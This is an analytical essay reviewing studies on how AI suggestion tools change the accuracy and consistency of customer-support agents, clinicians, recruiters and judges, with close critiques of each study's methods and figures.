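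Access to the tool cut the time it took to identify the customer's problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customers rated about 15% of chats on a scale from one to five. The average rating rose by 0.04 from 3.46, and the share of ratings of one or two fell by 1.2 percentage points from 35%. These figures cover everyone who had access, including the many who seldom used the tool. The estimated rise in rating is 0.18 for a worker who went from using no suggestions to using one in every chat.

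After 38% of chats, customers came back with the same problem within three days. The tool had no effect on this rate. The estimate is much more precise than the software company's, and it rules out an average change of more than about half a percentage point in either direction.

Repeat contacts are an imperfect measure of errors, because customers may return after a right answer they did not like or give up after a wrong one. But Ni and colleagues have a plausible reason why repeat contacts did not change. Alibaba's rules determine what workers may do for a customer, and those rules stayed the same. The tool could help workers find the relevant solution sooner and explain it better, but it could not add new solutions.

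The conversations did change. Workers with the tool replied faster, even near the end of the chat, when the tool no longer offered suggestions. Their customers wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often just confirmed what the worker had said. Customers seem to have liked being asked for less, and this apparently did no harm on average, since they did not come back more often.

The researchers did not compare different workers' messages with each other, so the experiment cannot show whether behaviour converged. Workers' messages became longer and used a wider vocabulary in the opening stage of the chat, where the tool makes its suggestions, with no detectable change later. If the workers began to sound alike, it was probably in their diagnosis and first proposal.

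### Alibaba's weakest and strongest workers

Ni and colleagues divided the workers into fifths by their average rating in the four weeks before the experiment.

| Workers by earlier rating | Average rating of those with the tool, before and during | Estimated effect of access on rating | Estimated effect on repeat contacts (percentage points) | Share of chats in which they used a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
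| Lowest fifth | 2.18, then 2.98 | +0.81 | 0.0 | 39% |
| Second | 2.88, then 3.15 | +0.19 | −0.1 | 25% |
| Third | 3.27, then 3.41 | +0.08 | −0.2 | 22% |
| Fourth | 3.64, then 3.67 | −0.02 | −0.3 | 18% |
| Highest fifth | 4.01, then 3.85 | −0.28 | +0.9 | 18% |

The effects on ratings are statistically significant in every fifth except the fourth. The only significant effect on repeat contacts is the rise in the highest fifth.

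Among workers with the tool, the gap in ratings between the highest and lowest fifths shrank from 1.8 points to less than 0.9. The researchers estimate that about a quarter of the narrowing happened because the best workers' ratings fell.

Ratings for the lowest fifth of workers rose by 0.81 points, a very large change on a five-point scale, but their customers came back with the same problem as often as before. Either these workers became much more pleasant to deal with without solving more problems, or the ratings exaggerate their improvement.

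### How much of the narrowing is regression to the mean?

The ratings may well exaggerate it, because Ni and colleagues sorted workers by their ratings in the same four weeks that serve as the "before" period. Anyone who fell into the lowest fifth through bad luck would probably have improved in the next four weeks without any help.

Random assignment can solve this problem, because unlucky workers without the tool bounce back too, but only if the researchers compare each fifth of workers with the tool to the same fifth without it. The regression they report doesn't appear to do that. It adjusts for each worker's usual level and for daily changes that all workers share, but it lists no term for the lowest fifth drifting upwards and the highest drifting downwards on their own. Among workers without the tool, those opposite drifts largely cancel out in the shared daily changes, so subtracting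 those changes removes little of the drift in any one fifth.

The figures fit this reading. The estimated effect for the lowest fifth, 0.81, is almost identical to the raw rise in their ratings, 0.80. If the ratings of similar workers without the tool had also recovered, comparing the two groups should have lowered the estimate.

Workers had about 37 ratings each in the earlier four weeks. Individual ratings vary so much that, by a rough calculation, an average of 37 would typically miss a worker's true level by about 0.3 points, and luck would account for about a fifth of the variance between workers' averages. Even without the tool, the lowest fifth would then rise by about 0.2 points in the following weeks and the highest fifth would fall by about 0.15. Correcting for this would leave most of the gain at the bottom but only about half of the loss at the top.

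The distortion could be larger, because workers with few ratings have the most erratic averages and are the most likely to fall in an extreme fifth. The lowest fifth probably had relatively few ratings. The simple average of the five groups' effects on ratings is 0.15, well above the overall effect of 0.04, which suggests that only a small part of the data came from the lowest fifth.

However, the researchers report that their results hold when they sort workers by other measures, such as speed. That should make the fifth a worker is placed in depend less on a lucky run of ratings. The tool's average effects are not in doubt either, since they do not depend on how the workers were sorted.

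### Why the best workers may have done worse

Ni and colleagues think that the tool led the top fifth of workers to switch more often between customers. A worker who can open a chat with one click may use the time saved to turn to another customer, leaving the first waiting for the next reply.

The researchers used message logs to track when workers left a chat to write to another customer and then returned. They estimate that using the tool in every chat would raise the time the highest fifth spent away from a chat by 27%, though the estimate is only marginally significant. In the other fifths, time away either fell or did not clearly change. The highest fifth would also reply 9% more slowly over the whole chat and 19% more slowly in its final stage. Nearly all of their extra repeat contacts came within ten minutes, as though customers had returned to finish an interrupted conversation.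 These workers used the tool in only 18% of their chats, so the actual effects were about a fifth as large.

The researchers tested four other explanations:

- The best workers might have received harder cases or worse suggestions. But the mix of problems was similar in every fifth, and the tool's diagnosis matched the category that the worker finally recorded about equally often.
- They might have relied too heavily on bad suggestions. But they used the tool less than half as often as the lowest fifth did.
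- They might have wasted time deciding whether to accept a suggestion. But they took 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 7.7 in the lowest fifth.
- They might have had more chats to handle at once. But they had no more than workers in the highest fifth without the tool.

The evidence against reliance on bad suggestions is weaker than it looks. The highest fifth of workers used a suggestion in 19.7% of chats when the tool's diagnosis matched the category they later recorded, and in 15.5% when it didn't. For the lowest fifth, the figures were 40.4% and 37.0%. Neither group was very selective, and a strong worker who is no more selective than a weak one can lose more accuracy, because wrong suggestions replace more answers that would have been right. In the earlier arithmetic, Marta became less accurate even though she accepted wrong suggestions at the same rate as Joel. In an anonymous survey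 five months after the experiment, about half of the 35 top-ranked Alibaba workers who left a comment raised concerns about the suggestions' accuracy.

Regression to the mean could also produce the switching pattern. In the weeks before the experiment, workers received lower ratings for chats in which they spent more time away. Workers in the highest fifth may therefore have had unusually few interruptions in those weeks, and workers in the lowest fifth unusually many. Time away would afterwards rise in the highest fifth and fall in the lowest, which is what the study reports.

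Ni and colleagues could settle much of this with data they already have. To check how many chats workers were handling, they compared people with and without the tool within the same fifth of workers. The same comparison for ratings, switching and repeat contacts would show how much the best workers really lost. For now, they say their evidence is consistent with disrupted workflow but don't call it proof.

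### Does AI usually narrow the gap?

Both support studies compare people who do the same job, and employers tend to fill a job with people of similar ability. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited a more varied group of 1,174 adults in Argentina. Some had at most a school diploma and less than half of a further degree, and the rest had completed more than half of one. Everyone studied several sources of information and answered an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

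Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With AI, the gap was 0.14, a reduction of 75%. Both groups improved, but the less educated group gained 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated group 0.83. Much of the gap returned in follow-up questions answered without the assistant.

The gains were large partly because the assistant could do most of the task itself. Participants who relied on it heavily tended to score well even when they put in little effort themselves. In the chat logs, the more educated participants wrote more detailed requests and organised their work with the assistant somewhat better, which may explain why the gap did not close completely.

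That kind of skill predicted who gained from ChatGPT in a smaller experiment. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend three days teaching themselves how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except a language model. On average, the ChatGPT group did better in an exam afterwards. Students who were good at questioning an AI and checking its answers gained a lot, while those who were bad at this gained little or even did worse. Neither their university grades nor their prior knowledge predicted who gained.

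This is weaker evidence about suggestion tools than it may seem, because the students rated their own skill with AI, and the exam measured what they had learned, not how well they worked while using the tool. Suggestion tools also require less skill with AI because they offer replies without being asked, though workers still have to notice when a reply is wrong. This lower requirement may partly explain why the weakest support workers benefit most from these tools.

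Evidence from other workplaces is mixed. Ni and colleagues cite another randomised experiment by Zhang and Narayandas, with AI suggestions in customer chats, as further evidence that less experienced workers gain more. Cruces and colleagues describe three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, in which a coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26% on average and helped the less experienced most. But they also cite data on more than 160,000 developers in which experienced developers made most of the gains. In a field experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs, AI advice made no difference to average revenue or profit, because the stronger businesses gained and the weaker ones lost.

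The Kenyan result is the clearest reason not to assume that AI always helps the weakest. In customer support, each AI suggestion concerns one customer's question, and the company's procedures limit what can go wrong. An entrepreneur who asks how to increase sales may get ten ideas, some bad for that business, and has to choose among them. If weaker entrepreneurs choose badly, more advice can leave them worse off.

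Both support tools also ran on models much weaker than today's, and better suggestions might reduce errors where the older ones did not. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks typical of their professions, either without AI or with one of 13 language models of different ages. Having any model raised the average grade by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, and each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. The newer models produced better work on their own, but people did no better work with them than with the older ones. Merali suggests that people stop improving their work once it seems good enough.

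If support workers do the same, newer tools may make them faster but leave almost as many problems unsolved. But Merali's participants had to consult a chatbot and put the finished work together themselves. At Alibaba, workers sent most of the suggestions they used without editing them, so any improvement in the suggestions would reach customers directly.

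## Clinicians: does closer agreement mean fewer errors?

The customer-support studies could measure errors only indirectly. Medicine offers a better test because a biopsy or a later scan can often show what was wrong with a patient. Researchers can therefore measure both how often clinicians agree and how often they are right.

Researchers usually use multi-reader studies to measure how AI affects clinicians' accuracy. Several clinicians read the same scans twice, once alone and once with the AI's output, usually several weeks apart so that they forget their first answers. The researchers compare both sets of readings with a reference answer from biopsies, follow-up or a panel of experts. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that a reader catches, and specificity is the share of normal cases that the reader calls normal.

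### When agreement and accuracy rise together

In most of these studies, AI makes readers more alike and more accurate. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) report an especially large gain. Thirteen American doctors looked for eight abnormalities, such as a missing heart ventricle, in 750 still images. With AI, their sensitivity rose from 54.2% to 88.5% and their specificity from 80.7% to 87.9%.

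The doctors' agreement, measured by Kendall's tau-b, was 0.26 without AI and 0.72 with it. Tau-b is a correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and measures how similarly two readers rank the images. The abstract gives these values as 26% and 72%, but they are not the share of images on which the doctors gave the same answer. Part of the rise may come from the study's design. Without AI, the doctors reported anything that looked abnormal and did not know which eight findings would count. With AI, the screen showed them the tool's results for those eight findings. Seeing the same list of findings might have raised agreement even without the tool's results.

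The AI was wrong in 12% of cases, and the doctors usually followed it, repeating 70% of its misses and about three-quarters of its false alarms. The published percentages are not entirely consistent. Misses make up 26% of the AI's errors and false alarms 64%, which leaves 10% unexplained. The share of false alarms that the doctors rejected appears as 30%, 24% and 23% in different places, but only 24% matches the 76% that they followed.

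Doctors who repeat a wrong AI output might have made the same mistake without it. Working alone, they missed 46% of abnormal findings, so they would have missed many of the same ones anyway. But they wrongly flagged only 19% of normal findings, far less than three-quarters, so the AI probably caused most of the false alarms they repeated. Images that software misreads may also be hard for people to read, though, and separating the two explanations properly would take an experiment that deliberately gives doctors wrong advice.

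The doctors also seem to have added little to the AI's accuracy. The AI was right in 88% of cases, and doctors using it were right about as often, on both normal and abnormal findings. If they corrected about a quarter of its mistakes, they must have rejected a similar number of its right answers. Their closer agreement probably came mostly from following the same fairly accurate tool. At least one author is affiliated with Sonio, the company that makes the tool.

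Gains tend to be smaller where readers start out better. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* (Huo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), five doctors looked for hip fractures in 82 X-rays of children under eight. Kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.61. The abstract attributes this rise to the junior readers, but according to the methods section, the figures cover all five doctors.

Huo and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader finds a random abnormal scan more suspicious than a random normal one. A reader who guesses scores 0.5. The three junior doctors' average rose from 0.735 to 0.818. The two senior radiologists, who already scored about 0.87, gained about 0.01 each, which could easily be chance. The weaker readers narrowed the gap and, unlike in customer support, there was no sign that the stronger ones got worse.

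Radiologists in Singapore showed a similar but weaker pattern. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. Junior trainees caught 61.6% of the cancers with AI and 56.9% without it, while consultants gained two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement (kappa) rose from 0.54 to 0.60 among junior trainees and from 0.66 to 0.71 among consultants, but neither increase was statistically significant. The AI was right in 67% of its disagreements with junior trainees but only 55% of those with consultants, so consultants had less to gain by deferring to it.

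### A weak tool that helped, and one that changed little

Children with osteogenesis imperfecta have fragile bones, which can look odd on an X-ray after years of breaking and healing. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial tool that its maker had not specifically trained on such patients. Seven radiologists read 336 images from 48 children. The AI alone was right on 75% of examinations and the average radiologist on 83%. With the AI, the radiologists reached 91%, and their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.52 to 0.74.

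The earlier arithmetic showed that a tool can help workers who are more accurate than it is, provided they accept its right answers more readily than its wrong ones. These radiologists appear to have done so. On single images, the AI was right 82% of the time and the average radiologist 85%, so when the two disagreed, the radiologist was right slightly more than half the time. When radiologists switched to the AI's answer in the second round, they were right to do so 83% of the time. Based on these figures, they accepted its right answers at least five times as readily as its wrong ones. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the ratio was less than two. Every radiologist read without AI first, so some of the switches may reflect a second look at a difficult image.

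The improvement came mainly from fewer false alarms. The average radiologist wrongly flagged 32 normal images when working alone and 14 with the AI. But when Pauling and colleagues counted individual fractures, the average radiologist missed 41 of 206 alone and 47 with the AI. The AI itself missed 80, and its suggestions seem to have led radiologists to dismiss some real fractures as well as many false ones. Overall accuracy doesn't show this trade-off, which matters if a missed fracture does more harm than an unnecessary follow-up.

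Pauling and colleagues also found 86 instances in which at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. These were their first readings, made before they had seen the AI's output, so the result doesn't show that they overruled it. A majority that large is also much more reliable than one radiologist deciding alone.

Agreement does not always rise with AI. Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, had six readers score the scans of 100 patients for suspicion of prostate cancer. Agreement between readers (kappa) was 0.584 without AI and 0.573 with it, and accuracy barely changed. The readers changed only 35 of their 600 scores after seeing the AI's assessment, and the two trainees made 19 of those changes. Five of the 15 suspicious scores that readers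 lowered belonged to patients with significant cancer, so the changes were not reliably improvements.

In an earlier study of the same software, Winkel and colleagues found that agreement (kappa) rose from 0.22 to 0.36. Those readers had a break between their two readings, whereas Ponsiglione and colleagues showed the AI's assessment immediately after each reader gave a score. People may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given. The two studies also used different versions of the scoring system and different reference answers, so timing may not explain the difference in results.

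### What laboratory reading leaves out

Abnormal cases are far more common in these studies than in a clinic, because researchers need enough of them to measure sensitivity. For example, a third of the fetal images were abnormal. At the sensitivity and specificity that the doctors reached with AI, about 79% of the images they called abnormal in such a set would actually be abnormal. If only one image in 100 were abnormal, that share would fall to about 7%. Doctors might also become less alert if they rarely saw an abnormal image.

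The readers also had less information than usual. Pauling and colleagues withheld earlier X-rays and clinical details, and Morisset and colleagues used still images instead of the whole examination a doctor would normally have. AI may look more useful when it makes up for some of this missing information. Several of these studies put the unaided reading first for everyone, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

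Most importantly, these readings don't affect any patient's care. In a clinic, someone has to notice the output during a busy shift, order the right test and persuade the patient to take the treatment. A more accurate reading helps the patient only if it changes one of those later steps.

### Alerts instead of ready answers

The tools described so far show the reader an answer. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool that instead checks what the clinician has already written. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow box with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened and heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist later confirmed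 a heart defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool, AI Consult, works. When a clinician finishes a field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of the relevant guidelines. The clinician then sees a colour, on average in less than three seconds. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can keep their decision.

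A yellow or red alert is still a suggestion, because it includes a reason and a proposed action, but it arrives after the clinician has formed a view. It should therefore affect agreement differently from a ready answer. Suppose two clinicians see children with the same mild cold, and one advises rest and fluids while the other recommends paracetamol. A tool that shows a ready answer would propose the same treatment to both, which would probably make their choices more alike. A checking tool should show both a green tick, and they would keep treating colds differently. If one prescribed an antibiotic, only that clinician would get an alert. In principle, alerts can therefore remove errors without removing harmless differences.

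The design also limits how far the software's mistakes spread, because a false alarm is the only way the software can mislead a clinician who is right.

The tool's main weakness is false reassurance. When independent doctors reviewed Penda's records, they found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the tool's last check of the diagnosis was red, and in 21% where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68% and 34%. The colours do help identify errors, but a clinician who stopped checking when the tool showed green would leave many errors in place.

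The timing of the checks also matters. Penda first tried running them only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and going back on it was awkward. An earlier version of AI Consult gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits. It is plausible that alerts preserve independent judgment better than ready answers do, but Penda has not published a direct comparison.

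### The Penda Health study

Penda had standardised care long before it used a language model. In 2019 and 2020 it added decision trees to its electronic records to remind clinicians what to do for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, with help from other quality programmes. But the system was narrow, and clinicians who all follow the guideline for one disease can still fail to recognise another. Korom and colleagues report that large gaps remained in how clinicians took histories, made diagnoses and managed patients.

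In the 2025 study, Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. From 30 January to 18 April, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups add up to 39,579, probably because someone swapped two digits.

A panel of 108 doctors read the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and judged whether each contained a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the software. The error rates below are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

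| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool | Relative reduction | Agreement between two raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% | 0.26 |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% | 0.22 |

These reductions are useful, and all four are statistically significant in the main analysis. But raters still found a treatment error in half of the visits with the tool. The last column gives some reason to question their ratings, because two doctors who read the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error, even though they had been trained and given worked examples.

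Random disagreement among raters would tend to hide a real difference between the groups, not create one. A systematic preference for fuller notes is more worrying, because the raters saw only the notes, so a clinician who wrote down more could appear to have given better care. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Ratings by OpenAI's own models showed an even larger reduction in treatment errors (22% with GPT-4.1), perhaps because language models tend to give higher ratings to notes that another model has helped to improve.

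The tool did little until managers pushed clinicians to use it. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiastic staff as coaches and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits ending with a red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other group. Most clinicians improved, but the 10% who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end. Korom and colleagues did not measure whether different clinicians treated similar patients more alike.

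Clinicians with the tool did show signs of learning. The share of their visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Since the first check comes before any advice on that part of the visit, clinicians were apparently avoiding mistakes that the tool had previously flagged. It is less clear what they learned. For example, missing vital signs triggered a red alert, so a clinician who started recording a child's temperature may have begun measuring it, or may have already been measuring it and only begun writing it down.

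Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated by clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients may also be poor judges of treatment. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because they got the medicines they wanted.

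Seventeen of the study's 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. Random assignment and raters who did not know which group they were rating helped protect against bias, but an independent test was needed.

### A trial that followed the patients

The next test began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the authors held stock options in Penda.

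The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

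Adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The busiest clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other. Even so, it was misleading for Michigan Public to describe the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, since the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a halving of treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The result therefore rules out a dramatic benefit but not a modest one. The comparison may also understate the tool's potential, because some clinicians in the control group had probably used it a few weeks earlier, and this time there was no extra campaign to make people follow the alerts.

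As in the first study, the records looked better when clinicians had the tool. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan in visits where the clinician had it. More specific checks found less improvement. For example, clinicians with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for feverish patients.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) gives a strong reason not to rely on doctors who see only the notes. At two clinics in Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined patients, wrote care plans and revised them after feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic separately examined and treated the same patients, and later compared the health worker's two plans for each patient without knowing which was which. The full study covered 660 visits,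 but because of an early software fault, only 491 could be used for these blind comparisons.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful. University doctors who read the notes afterwards also preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to their own. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

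These results show that feedback can make a plan more convincing to an expert reader without bringing it closer to the judgment of a doctor who has met the patient. The clearest gains in both Penda studies were in expert readers' ratings, so the real reduction in errors may be smaller than those ratings suggest. But Penda's clinicians had different training, used software that worked differently, and were treating their own patients, so these results don't rule out a real improvement there.

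In both settings, the effect of the advice also depended on what clinicians did with it. In Nigeria, health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and they were only slightly more likely than chance to pick those that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. In the Kenyan trial, the family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed 20% of those alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all. The reviewers considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28% of cases.

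## When workers ignore good suggestions and accept wrong ones

Clinicians in Nairobi often left correct warnings unresolved, while the American doctors who read fetal scans repeated most of the software's mistakes. A shared tool makes work more uniform only if people follow it to a similar degree, and how much it reduces errors depends on which suggestions they follow.

### Recruiters who overruled a hiring test

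In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that hire for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover was a constant problem, with the typical worker leaving after 99 days, the first several weeks of which were paid training. The companies brought in an online test of skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm used the answers to rate each applicant green for high potential, yellow for moderate or red for low. The companies encouraged recruiters to use these ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

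Sites began using the test at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. Using the test lengthened the average stay in the job by about 25%, which suggests that its advice was useful.

They then looked at how often each of 445 recruiters went against the test, for example by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. Suppose ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for five jobs. A recruiter who hires four greens and one yellow has passed over six greens for that yellow, which counts as six exceptions. Hiring five yellows would produce 50, the most possible, so this recruiter's exception rate is 6 out of 50, or 12%. The actual average was 22%.

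Recruiters who overruled the test more often made worse hires. Among recruiters at the same site with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher (roughly ten percentage points) hired people whose stays were 6% shorter. If recruiters had overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so most should have made better hires.

Because sites used the same test differently, they also benefited from it to different degrees. The test lengthened stays by about 25% at a site with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a site with a rate one standard deviation above average.

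Hoffman and colleagues did not assign recruiters at random to follow or overrule the test. They also could not see job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have made an exception. But the result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely to happen.

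They also compared people hired as exceptions with higher-scoring applicants whom the same recruiter passed over at first and hired in a later month. Among applicants passed over for a red applicant, greens stayed 14% longer than the red and yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellow, a difference that could be due to chance. Recruiters also didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays to get faster workers. Output per hour, available for about a quarter of hires, was no higher among people hired by recruiters who made many exceptions.

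This is good evidence that the average exception was a mistake, though some exceptions were probably right. These recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn which of their hunches were wrong. The researchers suggest that companies could limit exceptions or give recruiters more feedback on how their hires turn out. They warn that limits could demoralise recruiters and would also stop those with useful knowledge from acting on it. Such knowledge may matter more in skilled jobs.

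### One risk score, 99 judges

Virginia's courts are a harder case, because judges have aims other than the one the tool serves. Since 2002, the state has used a checklist to estimate which people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences are likely to commit another serious crime. The original version added up points for things like age, sex, employment and criminal record. If the total is low enough, the form recommends an alternative to the usual sentence, such as probation. The judge can ignore the recommendation.

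Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, tested whether recommendations for alternatives to jail or prison affected judges' sentences. They compared defendants who scored just below the cutoff for a recommendation with those just above it, since the two groups should be almost identical apart from the recommendation. Defendants who narrowly qualified for an alternative were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges granted an alternative to fewer than half of the defendants recommended for one.

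Judges also differed greatly in how often they followed the recommendation. *Assessing Risk* (2019) gives figures for 99 judges in the 2016 fiscal year, after the state had revised the checklist. The average judge gave the alternative sentence to 41% of low-risk offenders, but one gave it to 7% and another to 85%. The judges had about 34 such offenders each. If they had all been equally inclined to follow the recommendation, chance would have produced a range of roughly 20% to 62%, so most of the extreme figures probably reflect real differences.

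Some of those differences came from the local supply of treatment, since judges can't send offenders to drug programmes that don't exist. In a survey, 70% of responding judges called local treatment services less than adequate. In the areas with the fewest services, judges gave low-risk offenders an alternative without jail 44% of the time, compared with 71% in the areas with the most. Other judges distrusted the method, including one who likened using the worksheets to going to a psychic.

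A common score can even create differences between judges who would otherwise have agreed. Suppose two judges would both have sent a defendant to prison for a year. If the form recommends probation and only one judge follows it, the sentence now depends on who hears the case. If the judges had disagreed at first and both followed the form, it would have removed a difference. We can't tell from the range of 7% to 85% which happened more often in Virginia, because we don't know how much the same judges would have differed without the form.

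Stevenson and Doleac found that judges' departures from the recommendations tended to favor young defendants. Defendants under 23 were six or seven percentage points more likely to receive an alternative to incarceration than older defendants with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. The checklist raises young people's risk scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had always followed the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, rather than the four points it actually rose.

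Not all of this seems to be under-reliance, because the checklist predicts only reoffending, while a judge must also decide how much a 19-year-old is to blame. Other departures are harder to defend. Among defendants whose scores were too high for the tool to recommend an alternative, judges were about three percentage points less likely to grant one to black defendants than to white defendants with similar scores. The racial gap in sentences did not clearly change statewide, but it grew among the judges whom the tool influenced most.

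The tool did not clearly reduce crime either. In the 2019 analysis, judges shifted jail and prison time from low scorers to high scorers, total incarceration of eligible offenders stayed about the same, and there was no robust fall in reoffending. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that incarceration would have fallen if judges had strictly followed the tool, but young defendants would have received longer sentences. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, in which judges who relied on the tool imposed markedly less jail time. This is partly compatible with the 2019 result, since a tool can shorten sentences for low-risk offenders without reducing the total if judges become harsher with everyone else.

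### Workers who follow less when someone is watching

Recruiters and judges may ignore advice because they trust their own judgment. Workers may also ignore it because they worry about how they will look if they follow it. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 American freelancers to sort 50 blurred photographs into categories such as bear, bottle and truck. They chose an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could switch if the two differed. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

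A human resources specialist would then rate the workers, and those ratings would influence who got a second job at double the pay. For a third of the workers, chosen at random, the specialist would see only how many final answers were right. For the others, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was told to judge only how accurate they would be if they repeated the task with the same help.

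Workers adopted the AI's answer for 30.5% of photographs when nobody could see them switch, and for 26.2% when the specialist could. Their final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better.

The watched workers also became no choosier about which advice to take. Almog calculated that if the workers with private switching had rejected a random 14% of the recommendations they accepted, they would have lost almost exactly as much accuracy as the watched workers did.

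Almog also told half of the watched workers that the specialist knew about their strong record on the platform, but this made no difference. The workers' fears had some basis. When some of them later rated one another's results, with a bonus that depended on picking accurate partners, they lowered a colleague's rating slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer.

Employers may therefore reduce adherence just by measuring it. At Penda, however, clinicians acted on more alerts once managers began comparing them with their peers. The results probably differ because Penda's managers made it clear they wanted clinicians to respond, while the freelancers had to guess what was wanted. Many freelancers apparently thought that frequent switching would make them look unsure.

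If workers had accepted every recommendation, their accuracy would have been 85%, higher than either group achieved. They simply relied on the recommendations too little, and more trust would have helped nearly everyone. In many jobs, though, workers who come to trust AI more also accept more of its mistakes.

### Automation bias and the effort of saying no

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. It can lead workers to follow wrong suggestions (errors of commission) or to overlook problems that the tool did not point out (errors of omission). For example, a Penda clinician might see a green light, stop looking, and miss a problem.

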